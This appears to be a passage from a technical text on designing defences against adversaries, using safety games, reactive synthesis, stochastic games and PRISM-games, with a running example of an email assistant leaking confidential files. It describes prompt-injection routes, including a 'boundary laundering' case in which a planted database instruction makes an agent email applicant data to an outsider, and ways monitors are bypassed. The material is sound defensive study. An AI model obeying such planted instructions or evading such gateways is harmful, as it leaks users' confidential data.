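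The hardest input to estimate is what the terrorists believe about the marshals. Those beliefs may depend on what the terrorists expect the officials to do, which depends in turn on what the officials think the terrorists believe, and so on. Game theorists usually avoid this chain by assuming that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs. Rios and Rios Insua consider this unrealistic for terrorism, where both sides try to hide information. Their method follows the chain until the officials have no more information on which to base an estimate, then uses a distribution that expresses ignorance, such as one in which every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The analyst should check whether changing this distribution would change the recommendation.

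The method also assumes that terrorists choose whatever gives them the highest expected benefit, and that the analyst has listed all of their options. *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* describes many ways to respond to a defence, including switching targets, hiding from the defence, attacking it or tolerating its effects. If the analyst leaves one out, the model gives it a probability of zero, and running more simulations won't reveal the mistake.

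### Models with a response after the attack

In *defender-attacker-defender models*, the defender prepares, the attacker sees the preparations and chooses an attack, and the defender then tries to limit the damage. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) presents a probabilistic version for bioterrorism and demonstrates it with invented data. These models partly address Brown and Cox's criticism, because the attacker's choice can vary with the defence.

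To use such a model, an analyst needs to know what the attacker wants, what the attacker expects to succeed and how well the defender can respond afterwards. A mistake about the attacker's aims can be serious, as the example of attacks A and B shows. Suppose the attacker can't do any research, and the defender believes that the attacker only wants the attack to succeed. The defender protects only B and expects 60,000 deaths. But if the attacker actually wants to kill as many people as possible, A is the better option, killing 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 300,000 people on average, five times what the defender predicted.

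Another version of the model needs no assumption about what the attacker wants. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security* describes how a defender with a limited budget can choose the investments that minimise the maximum risk from anything the attacker might do. In the example, this again means splitting the defence. The expected death toll is then at most 120,000, whichever attack the attacker chooses. If the attacker can also do research, the limit rises to the 144,000 in the table. The defender has to count research among the attacker's options, or the calculated limit will be too low.

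### Forecasts and bounds

Ezell and colleagues are right that analysts can give an attacker's choices probabilities, and that these can help officials decide how to spend money. The decision to use marshals was the same for any probability of attack above 0.31, so the forecast did not have to be very accurate. But Brown and Cox are also right that such a forecast depends on what the attacker knows and wants, and may stop being accurate once the attacker learns about it.

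But a forecast does not limit what an attacker can achieve. With marshals on board, the officials' forecast implies a 0.75 × 0.1 = 7.5% chance of a successful hijacking. If the terrorists are certain to attack, the chance is 10%. Whatever the terrorists decide, the chance is at most 10%, provided that the officials are right about how often a hijacking would succeed. The 7.5% figure is correct only if they are also right about how often terrorists attack. A report on radiation detectors by PNNL, a US national laboratory, similarly recommends evaluating a detector against a competent adversary who chooses the least favourable distribution.

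The mail company can use forecasts in the same way. It could estimate how many hostile senders know which type of message its filter misses, which could help it decide whether a better filter is worth the cost. But the estimate doesn't limit what any one of those senders can do.

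## Worst-case guarantees and two-player games

The mail company can limit what a hostile sender can do even if it hasn't estimated how likely an attack is. To do this, it needs a worst-case guarantee that no confidential file gets out, whatever anyone writes. Engineers look for a policy that provides this guarantee by solving a *safety game*, a two-player game in which the system tries to stay out of a set of failure states forever and the environment tries to force it into one.

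### Working backwards from a leak

The company first has to assign each choice to either the system or the environment. Instructions planted in an email can steer the language model inside the assistant, so a cautious analyst assigns the model's choices to the environment. That leaves the system with only the code that planted text cannot change, in this case a mail gateway that contains the filter and handles every message to an outsider.

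| State | Who moves | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Work: no confidential file opened yet | Environment | Work, File read, Finished |
| File read: the assistant has opened a confidential file | Environment | File read, Outgoing, Finished |
| Outgoing: a message to an outsider is waiting | Gateway | Filter |
| Filter: the filter checks the message | Environment, by its choice of type | Leak for the missed type, otherwise File read |
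| Leak | Nobody | Leak |
| Finished | Nobody | Finished |

The environment settles the type only in Filter, because the gateway has to act without knowing whether a message is of the missed type.

The solution takes three steps:

1. Mark the failure states.
2. Mark every environment state with at least one move into a marked state, and every system state whose moves all lead to marked states.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing.

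Researchers call the set of marked states the *attractor* of the failure states. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) explains that the opponent can force a failure within i steps from any state marked in round i.

In the mail game, the analyst starts by marking Leak. In round one, the analyst adds Filter because the sender can pick the missed type. The calculation does not use the filter's failure rate of 1/1,000. In round two, the analyst adds Outgoing because the gateway's only move leads to Filter. Round three adds File read, round four adds Work, and round five adds nothing. Sessions start in Work, so a sender can force a leak in four moves and no worst-case guarantee exists.

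Now suppose the gateway records whether the assistant has opened a confidential file, and may block messages. Blocking gives Outgoing a second move, back to File read. The analyst marks Leak and then Filter, but Outgoing now has a move to an unmarked state, so the marking stops there. The system's safe actions are the moves that lead to unmarked states, and in Outgoing the only one is to block. The resulting hard rule is that once the assistant has opened a confidential file, the gateway blocks all mail to outsiders for the rest of the session. Under this rule Work is safe, even against a sender who knows the blind spot.

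The rule also blocks legitimate messages. If an employee asks the assistant to read a confidential contract and email the supplier the delivery date, which isn't secret, the gateway stops the email.

*Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) reports that the time needed to compute an attractor grows in proportion to the number of moves in the graph, so large games are manageable. The answer is also conclusive, because from every state one of the two players has a winning strategy, a theorem given in *Games on Graphs* (2024). If the environment wins from Work, no gateway with the same moves can rule out a leak, although a gateway that makes secret random choices might make one unlikely.

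### When a specification asks for too much

A gateway that blocks every message also wins the safety game, so the company needs a second requirement that every legitimate message eventually goes out. *Reactive synthesis* is the automatic construction, from requirements like these, of a system that keeps receiving inputs and producing outputs. Alonzo Church posed the problem in 1962, and Pnueli and Rosner studied it for requirements written in temporal logic in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (1989).

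A specification is *realizable* if some system meets it for every possible sequence of inputs. In *Synthesis of Designs*, Pnueli (2006) credits Rosner with requiring that these include inputs from an adversary. According to Pnueli, a specification can be unrealizable because it contradicts itself or because it requires clairvoyance, meaning that the right output now depends on an input that has not arrived yet. For example, a system cannot follow a rule to send a message only if the recipient will never forward it, because it would have to know what the recipient will do later.

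The mail company's two requirements conflict for a related reason. Suppose the filter finds nothing suspicious in two messages, one legitimate and the other containing a confidential file in a format the filter misses. The gateway must send the first and block the second, but it cannot tell them apart. No gateway with this filter can meet both requirements against an unrestricted sender, so a synthesis tool would report that the specification is unrealizable.

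### Assumptions and the attacker who breaks them

Designers usually repair an unrealizable specification by adding an assumption about the environment. The system then has to meet its guarantees only if the assumption holds:

assumption → guarantee

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, describe a circuit that must eventually grant every request but may not issue a grant in the step after a cancellation or another grant. An environment that cancels at every step makes this impossible. It is enough to assume that each request is followed by some later step without a cancellation. Assuming that nobody ever cancels would also work, but a circuit built on that assumption would ignore the cancel signal. The weakest sufficient assumption would restrict the environment least, but Chatterjee and colleagues show that sometimes no single weakest one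 exists.

Their method first removes as few environment moves as possible from the game, then adds fairness conditions, which require the environment to keep making certain moves if it keeps getting the chance. In the mail game without the hard rule, removing any one of three moves makes Work safe. The company can assume that nobody gets the assistant to open a confidential file, that nobody gets it to write to an outsider afterwards, or that nobody writes the missed type.

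Each repair removes one move, but they give very different protection. The company can enforce the assumption about opening files by taking away the assistant's access to them, and the one about writing to outsiders with the hard rule. It cannot stop a sender from writing the missed type, so that assumption holds only until an attacker discovers which type is missed. An unenforced assumption does not restrict the attacker, and an attacker who reads the list of assumptions learns what to try.

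Some tools also build assumptions into the form of the specification to save computing time, which in general can grow doubly exponentially with the specification's length. In *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues solve a useful class of specifications with effort quadratic in the number of the system's states. These specifications require certain events to keep happening if certain other events keep happening. *Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications* (2020) instead describes limiting the number of states the environment can have. This limit suits a hardware component of known design better than a person using a computer.

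Even a small violation of an assumption can void the whole guarantee. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* gives the example of a flight control system built to handle fewer than 100 planes at once. When one plane too many arrives, the formula "assumption → guarantee" is true whatever happens next, so the system could stop serving planes altogether and still meet its specification. A system can even meet its specification by forcing the environment to break the assumption. The paper compares this to a coach who promises to win if none of his players gets hurt, and then injures one himself.

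The same paper reviews ways to reduce the effect. A *k-resilient* system keeps its guarantees through up to k violations if it then has enough time to recover. *Robust synthesis* is meant to ensure that small violations cause only small failures. Both make sense for an airport, which can catch up after a delay. They are less useful for the mail company, because it can't recall a leaked file and an attacker can easily commit one more violation than the design tolerates.

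### From hard rules to plans that outsiders cannot change

The gateway with its hard rule is a *deterministic monitor*, meaning that the same history always leads to the same decision. Chatterjee and colleagues note that only safety games have a most general winning strategy. A monitor can therefore leave an agent considerable freedom by allowing every action that leads to an unmarked state and blocking the rest.

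However, blocking individual unsafe actions does not ensure that agents complete their tasks. Dantas and colleagues review a study of agents that use tools to carry out transactions. A monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the *verifier tax* and warn that the finding rests on one study. The rules that a monitor enforces may also be wrong. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning, and a monitor enforces a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one.

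The hard rule blocks so much because it depends on a single fact about the session. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks where each piece of data came from. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts:

- A privileged language model reads only the user's request and writes a plan.
- A quarantined language model reads untrusted material but cannot use any tools.
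- An interpreter runs the plan, tracks the origin of every value and checks security policies before each tool call.

For the request about the delivery date, the plan would be to open the contract, have the quarantined model extract the date, and email the date to the supplier. An instruction planted in the contract can't add another email to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never receives the contract.

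*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *control-flow integrity* for the guarantee that only the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions, determine which sequences of tool calls are possible. The attacker may control anything the tools return, but not the request, the tool descriptions or the interpreter.

Control-flow integrity alone does not prevent a leak. A planted instruction could make the quarantined model return the contract's secret price instead of the delivery date, and the plan would then send the price to the supplier. Preventing this requires a data policy, such as one that forbids sending outsiders anything derived from a confidential file. Such a policy is narrower than the hard rule because it lets unrelated mail through, but it still blocks the harmless delivery date unless someone releases it. An attacker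 can also choose among branches already in the plan. If the plan is to reply at once to urgent messages and ask a manager about the rest, the attacker can mark a message as urgent.

### Several agents and several sessions

CaMeL was designed for one agent, and its guarantee can fail when agents delegate work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The coordinator got the data from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well.

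The coordinator and the database agent kept to their original plans. But the notification agent received the summary as part of its instructions, so its privileged model treated the planted text as a request from its user and added an email to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. They also prove that if agents may pass on tool output as part of an instruction, any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted data source lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent has it individually.

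Multi-CaMeL gives each agent two separate channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The table shows attack success rates in 949 tests per model and setting. The tests used no data policies, so they measure only the protection of the plans.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
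|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The figures in the middle column are averages over a fixed benchmark, so they are less reassuring than they look. Every successful attack used boundary laundering, and the job-applicant example shows how someone who knows about this gap can exploit it. The zeros for multi-CaMeL are also weaker evidence than the argument that untrusted text cannot reach the privileged model. GPT-5.5 scored zero even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the weakness of the benchmark's attacks rather than immunity to stronger ones.

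The argument also depends on correct software. CaMeL's interpreter can fail to track indirect influence. For example, it may still label a value as trusted when untrusted data determined whether the program changed that value. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw because it uses the same interpreter, so the current implementation may not provide the guarantee intended by the design.

Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of unprotected agents. But on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the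 agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data, and the data then required a step the plan did not include. The smaller losses for strong models suggest that better planners anticipate more of these steps.

An agent that saves a note in one session and reads it in the next may treat planted text as its own trusted memory. *SPA* (2026) addresses this by requiring a complete plan before any tool runs and by labeling saved data, so that restrictions on confidential or untrusted material still apply in later requests.

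### Moves missing from the model

A worst-case guarantee covers only the moves in the game, and real attackers may have others. The mail gateway blocks email, but suppose the assistant can also send calendar invitations. An attacker could make it paste a confidential file into an invitation to an outsider. Adding this move to the game creates a direct route from File read to Leak. The analyst then has to mark File read in round one and Work in round two, so the guarantee no longer holds, even though the calculation for the original game was correct.

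The same mismatch affects other work on robustness. *Science of Safe AI* notes that researchers often test vision systems against small, bounded changes to an image, while real cameras face rain and fog. The report also points out that monitors often lack ground truth while a system is running. The gateway, for instance, can only act on a confidential file if someone has labelled it confidential.

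Defenders of worst-case analysis can reply that a missing move is easier to fix than a missing attack text. Once the company routes invitations through the gateway, the fix covers every invitation, however it is worded. Engineers can also limit the number of exits and inspect each one, but they can't list every message an attacker might write.

Andrew Dickson argues more broadly against relying on formal verification for AI safety. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed that powerful machines should run only with a proof of safety, including DNA synthesisers that provably could not make dangerous sequences. Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has a symbolic model of biology accurate enough for this purpose. Proving a sequence harmless would require predicting its effects on the human body, but one of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered a single minimal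 cell for 20 simulated minutes. Engineers did verify landing software for the Perseverance Mars rover, but this ruled out bugs in the program, not a defective transistor or a failed landing. Dickson adds that a buyer can't easily check that a machine is the one the proof describes.

Omohundro replies that engineers can design systems to be verifiable from the start. He wants infrastructure, such as software, cryptography and hardware, that a specified class of attackers provably cannot break. He also expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and a simple trusted program could check a proof even if an untrusted AI wrote it. Dickson agrees that AI will help with proofs but thinks modelling and specification are harder.

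Much of the disagreement depends on what someone is trying to prove. A property of the gateway, such as "after the assistant opens a confidential file, no email passes", concerns code that engineers can examine completely. Proving that "no email from this assistant will ever harm anyone" would require accounting for every recipient and every later use of the message. Dickson's critique is strong against claims about harm but weak against claims about the gateway, as long as the company checks that the code it runs is the code it verified.

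### The cost of assuming the worst

Assuming that every sender is adversarial can rule out useful behaviour. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* observes that the flight control system might cope with far more than 100 planes unless they all signal an emergency at once. This is possible but very unlikely, and a system that gives up because it might fail is not useful.

One answer is to keep the worst-case guarantee where it exists and do as well as possible elsewhere. The paper describes *dominant* strategies, which do at least as well as any other strategy against every behaviour of the environment. Not every specification has a dominant strategy, but when one exists, it wins whenever winning is possible, so the designer doesn't lose any guarantee by using it.

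Another answer is to call in a human when the environment starts to behave like an opponent. In one method the paper reviews, the controller computes how an adversary could force a failure and monitors whether events follow that route. If they do, it alerts the operator some steps before the danger point. The mail gateway could similarly alert a reviewer when the assistant opens a confidential file and then writes to an outsider. The employee with the delivery date would have to wait but would not be refused. The guarantee would then depend on the reviewer, who may overlook a file.

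Most users are not adversaries, but a worst-case analysis covers them too because they can cause a leak by accident. CaMeL reduces this pessimism by trusting the user's request and distrusting only what the tools return. That trust is a weakness when an employee pastes a stranger's text into a request, because the text goes directly to the model that writes the plan.

### Errors that nobody chooses

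Hardware and software also fail at random. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* mentions *soft errors*, temporary faults that occur even in a perfectly implemented system. A soft error could erase the gateway's record that the assistant has opened a confidential file. If the analyst lets the environment cause such an error at any moment, Work again can't be guaranteed, but if the analyst leaves these errors out of the model, the claim that no file will ever leak is false for any real machine.

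The company can instead guarantee only that no file leaks as long as the gateway runs correctly, and then measure how often errors occur. Suppose the chance of an error while the gateway handles a message is at most p, whatever has happened before. The chance of any leak in n messages is then at most np, whatever strategy the sender uses. If p is one in a million, the chance of a leak in 1,000 messages is at most one in 1,000.

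As with the tool failure rates in the Datalog monitor, p can cover only errors that the sender cannot make more likely, and all other errors have to be modeled as moves in the game.

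## Stochastic games, with chance and choice in one model

Adding up small error probabilities works for the gateway when the only chance events are hardware faults. In many systems, chance also determines whether an inspection finds a file, and an attacker can choose where and how often to risk inspection. A stochastic game includes both the choices and the chance events in one model. Solving the game gives the lowest failure probability the system can guarantee against every attacker the model allows.

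### Shapley's model

Shapley (1953) defined stochastic games, which Solan and Vieille (2015) describe as the first general dynamic model of a game. A game has a finite number of states, and in each state two players each choose an action. The two actions together determine how much the first player receives and the probability of each possible next state. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* notes that Shapley required play to end with probability 1.

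To study leaks, an analyst can give the attacker a payoff of 1 if a leak occurs and 0 otherwise. The attacker's expected payoff is then the probability of a leak, which the attacker tries to maximise and the system tries to minimise.

The *value* of the game is the failure probability that results when both sides do this as well as possible. In symbols, with π for the system's policy and σ for the attacker's strategy:

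value = min over π of (max over σ of Pr(leak)) = max over σ of (min over π of Pr(leak))

In the first expression, the system commits to a policy and the attacker picks the best reply. In the second, the attacker commits first. Theorists call a game *determined* if the two are equal. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, note that this holds for finite games and goals such as reaching a leak. (In some games no rule reaches the value exactly, but rules exist that come as close as anyone likes.)

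Shapley also proved that his games have a stationary equilibrium, in which both players play optimally using rules that depend only on the current state. In *Stochastic games have a value*, Mertens and Neyman (1982) proved that a value also exists in never-ending games with finitely many states and actions in which late payoffs count as much as early ones.

### Two channels and one inspection

Suppose the assistant can send files by email or by calendar invitation, and the gateway has time to inspect only one channel each round. An attacker who has gained influence over the assistant tries one channel per round. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice.

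If the attacker uses the inspected channel, the gateway catches the attempt with probability 0.9, which ends the game safely. If the gateway misses it, nothing gets out and the next round begins. If the attacker uses the other channel, the file leaks with probability 0.5, and otherwise the next round begins. Every round ends the game with probability at least 0.5, so play ends with probability 1, as Shapley's model requires.

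The company's records show that past attempts used email in 90% of rounds. An analyst who treats this as a fixed distribution will always inspect email. Let v be the probability that the game ends in a leak. Then

v = 0.9 × 0.1v + 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5v)

which gives v ≈ 0.058. But an attacker who always uses invitations never meets an inspection. For that attacker v = 0.5 + 0.5v, so v = 1.

Alternating between the channels doesn't help, because an attacker who knows the schedule uses the other channel each time. The same is true of any schedule without randomness. The gateway can instead toss a fair coin in each round to decide which channel to inspect. Whichever channel the attacker uses, the gateway inspects it half the time, so

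v = 0.5 × 0.1v + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5v) = 0.25 + 0.3v

and v = 0.25/0.7 ≈ 0.357. The attacker can switch channels, remember every earlier round and know the gateway's policy, and the probability stays the same. The gateway can't do better either, because an attacker who tosses a fair coin gets the same equation against any inspection policy. The value of the game is therefore about 0.357.

This is poor protection. Even an inspection that always catches an attempt on the inspected channel lowers the value only to 0.333. Reducing the chance of a leak on the uninspected channel from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the value to 0.1. If the company closes one channel and always inspects the other, the value is zero.

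The 0.357 is the probability of a leak in one game, which ends when the gateway catches the attacker. If the attacker can return with a new account and play five games, the chance of at least one leak is about 89%.

### When one side sees the other's move

In a *turn-based* game, only one player chooses in each state, and the other can see the result before replying. In a *concurrent* game, such as the one above, both choose at once. Turn-based games are easier to solve, so an analyst may want to approximate a concurrent game with one.

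In the two-channel game, if the second player sees the first player's move, the value depends entirely on who moves first. If the gateway moves first, the attacker always uses the uninspected channel and the value is 1. If the attacker moves first, the gateway always inspects the channel being used and the value is 0.

A turn-based model in which the attacker moves second is safe but pessimistic. If the system moves second instead, the model can give a false guarantee, because the real gateway can't see the attempt before it decides where to look. Parker notes that researchers who modelled the same examples with and without turns found deficiencies in the turn-based versions.

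In a turn-based game with a goal like avoiding a leak, each player has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning it always picks the same action in the same state. In a concurrent game, the optimal policy may have to be random, as it is for the gateway. If a model only allowed deterministic policies, the gateway would appear unable to do anything to stop a leak.

### Solving the game by repetition

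The method for solving a Markov chain by repeated substitution also works for games, where it is called *value iteration*. The only difference is that each round must also account for the players' choices.

For a turn-based game, a state where the system chooses gets the lowest value among its actions, and a state where the attacker chooses gets the highest. For a concurrent game, the computer has to solve a small game in each state. In the two-channel game, this is the following table, where v is the result from the previous round:

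| | Attacker uses email | Attacker uses invitations |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway inspects email | 0.1v | 0.5 + 0.5v |
| Gateway inspects invitations | 0.5 + 0.5v | 0.1v |

Suppose the gateway inspects email with probability p. The computer finds the p that minimises the larger of the two column averages. This is a *linear program*, the standard problem of minimising a quantity subject to linear constraints. Here the answer is always p = 0.5, and each round replaces v with 0.25 + 0.3v.

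Starting from v = 0, the first three rounds give 0.25, 0.325 and 0.3475. Each round removes 70% of the remaining distance to 0.357. The result after n rounds is also the value of a game in which the attacker has only n attempts.

Because the results rise towards the true value, stopping early understates the risk. The error can be large even when each round changes the value only slightly. For example, if the original mail filter faces a sender who draws message types at random and never stops, the equation is v = 0.001 + 0.999v, so a leak eventually happens with probability 1. A program that stops once the value changes by less than 0.001 would stop after two rounds and report about 0.002.

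In *Symbolic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Turn-based Stochastic Games*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022) use a simple stopping rule based on the relative change between rounds, and mention more sophisticated ones. One approach, *interval iteration*, approaches the value from above and below. In the two-channel game, starting from v = 1 gives upper bounds of 0.55, 0.415 and 0.3745. After three rounds, the analyst knows that the value lies between 0.3475 and 0.3745, and can safely quote the upper figure.

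### What the guarantee costs under ordinary traffic

The coin toss gives a leak probability of 0.357 against everyone, including parties who behave like those in the company's records. Against such parties, always inspecting email gives 0.058, so choosing the coin toss for its guarantee makes a leak about six times as likely.

The company can also choose something in between. The table shows policies that inspect email with the same probability in every round.

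| Probability of inspecting email | Leak probability, recorded behaviour | Leak probability, worst attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.058 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.109 | 0.833 |
| 0.8 | 0.163 | 0.690 |
| 0.7 | 0.223 | 0.565 |
| 0.6 | 0.287 | 0.455 |
| 0.5 | 0.357 | 0.357 |

One way to choose is to limit the worst-case leak probability and then minimise the leak probability for recorded behaviour. If the company accepts a leak probability of at most 0.5 against any attacker, it can inspect email in about 64% of rounds, which gives a leak probability of about 0.26 for recorded behaviour.

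Another way is to estimate the share of games in which the attacker knows the policy. The coin toss has a lower average leak probability than always inspecting email when this share is above about 32%. The share is a forecast, with the usual weaknesses of forecasts about attackers, but the 0.357 does not depend on it.

### Checking a system that already exists

Once the company fixes the gateway's policy, only the attacker still has choices, and the game becomes a Markov decision process. The analyst just needs to find the attacker's best reply.

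Suppose the gateway inspects email with probability 0.8. An attacker who always uses invitations meets an inspection in 20% of rounds, so v = 0.2 × 0.1v + 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5v), or about 0.690. The same calculation for an attacker who always uses email gives about 0.122. Mixing the channels can't do better than always using invitations, so 0.690 is the bound for this gateway.

Checking is easier than designing in theory as well. Parker reports that a computer can find the best reply in a Markov decision process in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The corresponding problem for turn-based stochastic games is in NP ∩ co-NP, so there is a short proof whether the answer is yes or no. But nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds the answer. Value iteration still works well on many of these games in practice.

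Designers can therefore find a policy by any method, including machine learning, and then compute a bound for it. The bound is valid even if the policy is far from optimal. Parker suggests this approach for controllers trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning, which scales better than solving the game. He notes, however, that such controllers often work with continuous quantities such as position and speed, which standard model checkers do not handle.

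Fixing the policy also has a practical requirement. If the policy uses memory, the model needs extra states for whatever the policy remembers.

### PRISM-games

PRISM-games, a model checker for stochastic games, does these calculations for engineers. It extends an older tool for Markov chains and Markov decision processes. Users describe each component of a system separately, list the players and their actions, and write the property they want to check. The tool computes the answer and can produce the strategy that achieves it. Version 3.0, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues presented in 2020, added concurrent games.

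Users write properties in a logic called rPATL. It adds one feature to the probability formulas used for Markov chains, a list of players in double angle brackets. For the two-channel game, an engineer could write

⟨⟨gateway⟩⟩ P≤0.36 [F leak]

This means that the gateway has a policy that keeps the probability of ever reaching a leak at or below 0.36, whatever the other players do. It is true, because the value is 0.357. With a limit of 0.35 it would be false. The engineer can also ask for the number itself:

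⟨⟨gateway⟩⟩ Pmin=? [F leak]

The result is 0.357. The query ⟨⟨attacker⟩⟩ Pmax=? [F leak], which computes the highest leak probability the attacker can force, gives the same number because the game is determined. A time limit works as it does for chains, so ⟨⟨gateway⟩⟩ Pmin=? [F≤2 leak] gives 0.325, the result after two rounds of value iteration.

The result depends heavily on which players the formula lists. If the engineer writes ⟨⟨gateway, attacker⟩⟩ Pmin=? [F leak], the two work together to minimize the probability of a leak, and the answer is 0 because the attacker always uses the inspected channel. Adding the attacker to the list makes the mistake of letting one decision-maker control both sides.

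The logic can express more than whether a system reaches a bad state. One example in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* is the highest probability with which a robot can reach its goal within ten steps without crashing, however a second robot moves. The logic can also express bounds on expected values, such as the average number of crashes before the robot reaches its goal.

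Parker describes a case in which researchers used this kind of analysis to model a randomised protocol for managing energy use among many participants. They found that the protocol had weaknesses when some participants behaved selfishly, even with no outside attacker, and then showed that a simple incentive scheme reduced the problem.

### When aims only partly conflict

An employee may want a message delivered, or a supplier's agent may want a better price, without trying to cause a leak. Game theorists study such cases, where each player has their own goal, using *Nash equilibria*. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. PRISM-games can search for an equilibrium that maximises the sum of the players' results.

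*Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* describes two users who share a wireless channel and have enough energy for one transmission each. If both transmit at once, each transmission succeeds with probability q. If each user only wants their own message to get through, then in the best equilibria one user waits for the other, and both succeed with probability 1. If each wants to be among the first to transmit, both transmit immediately and succeed with probability q. The equipment is the same in both cases, so an analyst who is wrong about what the users want may predict certain success when the real probability is q.

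An equilibrium value describes the outcome when everyone follows their equilibrium strategy, and does not limit the harm if someone deviates. In *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022) describe three cars at an intersection, each of which can proceed or yield. In the equilibrium with the highest total score, car 2 yields and scores −5, while cars 1 and 3 proceed and score 5 each. If car 2 proceeds anyway, the cars collide and car 1's score falls to −1,000.

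Car 2 would also score −1,000, so it has a strong reason to yield. But in one variant of the example, a reckless driver scores −4.5 when all three cars proceed. This driver prefers proceeding to yielding by half a point, so the original strategies are no longer an equilibrium. If car 1 relies on the original analysis, a small mistake about another driver's preferences lowers its score from 5 to −1,000. Always yielding guarantees car 1 at least −10 whatever the others do, but this guaranteed score is much lower than 5.

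A player may even be able to harm others without losing anything. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with three investors who have €10 each. A common fund multiplies whatever they invest by a factor f and divides the result equally among them. If f is 2 and everyone invests everything, each makes a profit of €10. This is not an equilibrium, because an investor who puts in only €5 makes about €11.67, while the profits of the other two fall to about €6.67.

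If f is 3, everyone investing everything is an equilibrium with a profit of €20 each. If one investor withdraws completely, that investor still makes €20, but the other two make only €10 each. This is consistent with equilibrium, which only requires that no one can gain by deviating.

The definition also considers only one player changing strategy at a time, so two parties who deviate together may both gain. A game can also have several equilibria, and the players may not settle on the one the analyst computed. A public random signal can help with this. In a *correlated equilibrium*, the signal assigns each player an action, and no player gains by ignoring it. For the three cars, a signal that works like a traffic light can let car 2 go half the time and the other two go the other half. Each car then has an average score of 0, but only if all of them obey the signal.

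Computing equilibria is also harder than computing the value of a game with two opposed sides. For goals without a time limit, theorists do not know whether an exact equilibrium always exists in these games. The tools therefore look for strategies where no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating.

The mail company can use an equilibrium to predict how employees and suppliers will respond to a new rule, and to help choose a rule they have no reason to evade. To make a claim about the probability of a leak, the company should put everyone whose aims it can't vouch for on the opposing side and compute the value of that game.

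### An attacker who shifts the probabilities

An attacker has no choices to make within a Markov chain, but may be able to alter its probabilities. *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems* (Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis, 2021) studies an attacker who can change certain transition probabilities by at most a fixed amount. The analyst looks for the altered chain that does the most damage.

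They distinguish attackers who can only change the probabilities of existing transitions from attackers who can also add new ones. The four-state chain for the mail assistant shows how much the distinction matters. In the original chain, a session leaks with probability 0.00025. Suppose the attacker can change each probability out of Work and Filter by up to 0.01.

If the attacker can only change existing transitions, its best option is to raise the probability of moving from Work to Filter from 0.02 to 0.03, lower the probability of finishing from 0.08 to 0.07, and raise the probability of a leak at the filter from 0.001 to 0.011. A session then leaks with probability 0.0047, about 19 times the original probability. If the attacker can also add a direct transition from Work to Leak with probability 0.01, the leak probability rises to about 0.13, more than 500 times the original. The increases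 are this large because the limit of one percentage point is large compared with the probabilities that made the chain safe.

Oakley and colleagues found similar differences when they tested a robot moving on a five-by-five grid. Without an attack, the robot had a more than 95% chance of reaching its goal within 200 steps. An attacker who could change probabilities by up to 0.3 in five of the 25 states and add new transitions reduced that chance to nearly zero. An attacker who controlled three states and couldn't add transitions reduced it only to 85%. The attackers also differed in how many states they controlled, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the larger drop came from the new transitions.

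Another test used a protocol in which a computer joining a network picks an address at random. With 50,000 of 65,024 addresses already taken, the first pick causes a collision about 77% of the time, and the other computers have ten chances to report it. The attacker suppresses some of these reports. Suppressing the early reports did more damage than suppressing the late ones, so a designer would know to protect the early ones first.

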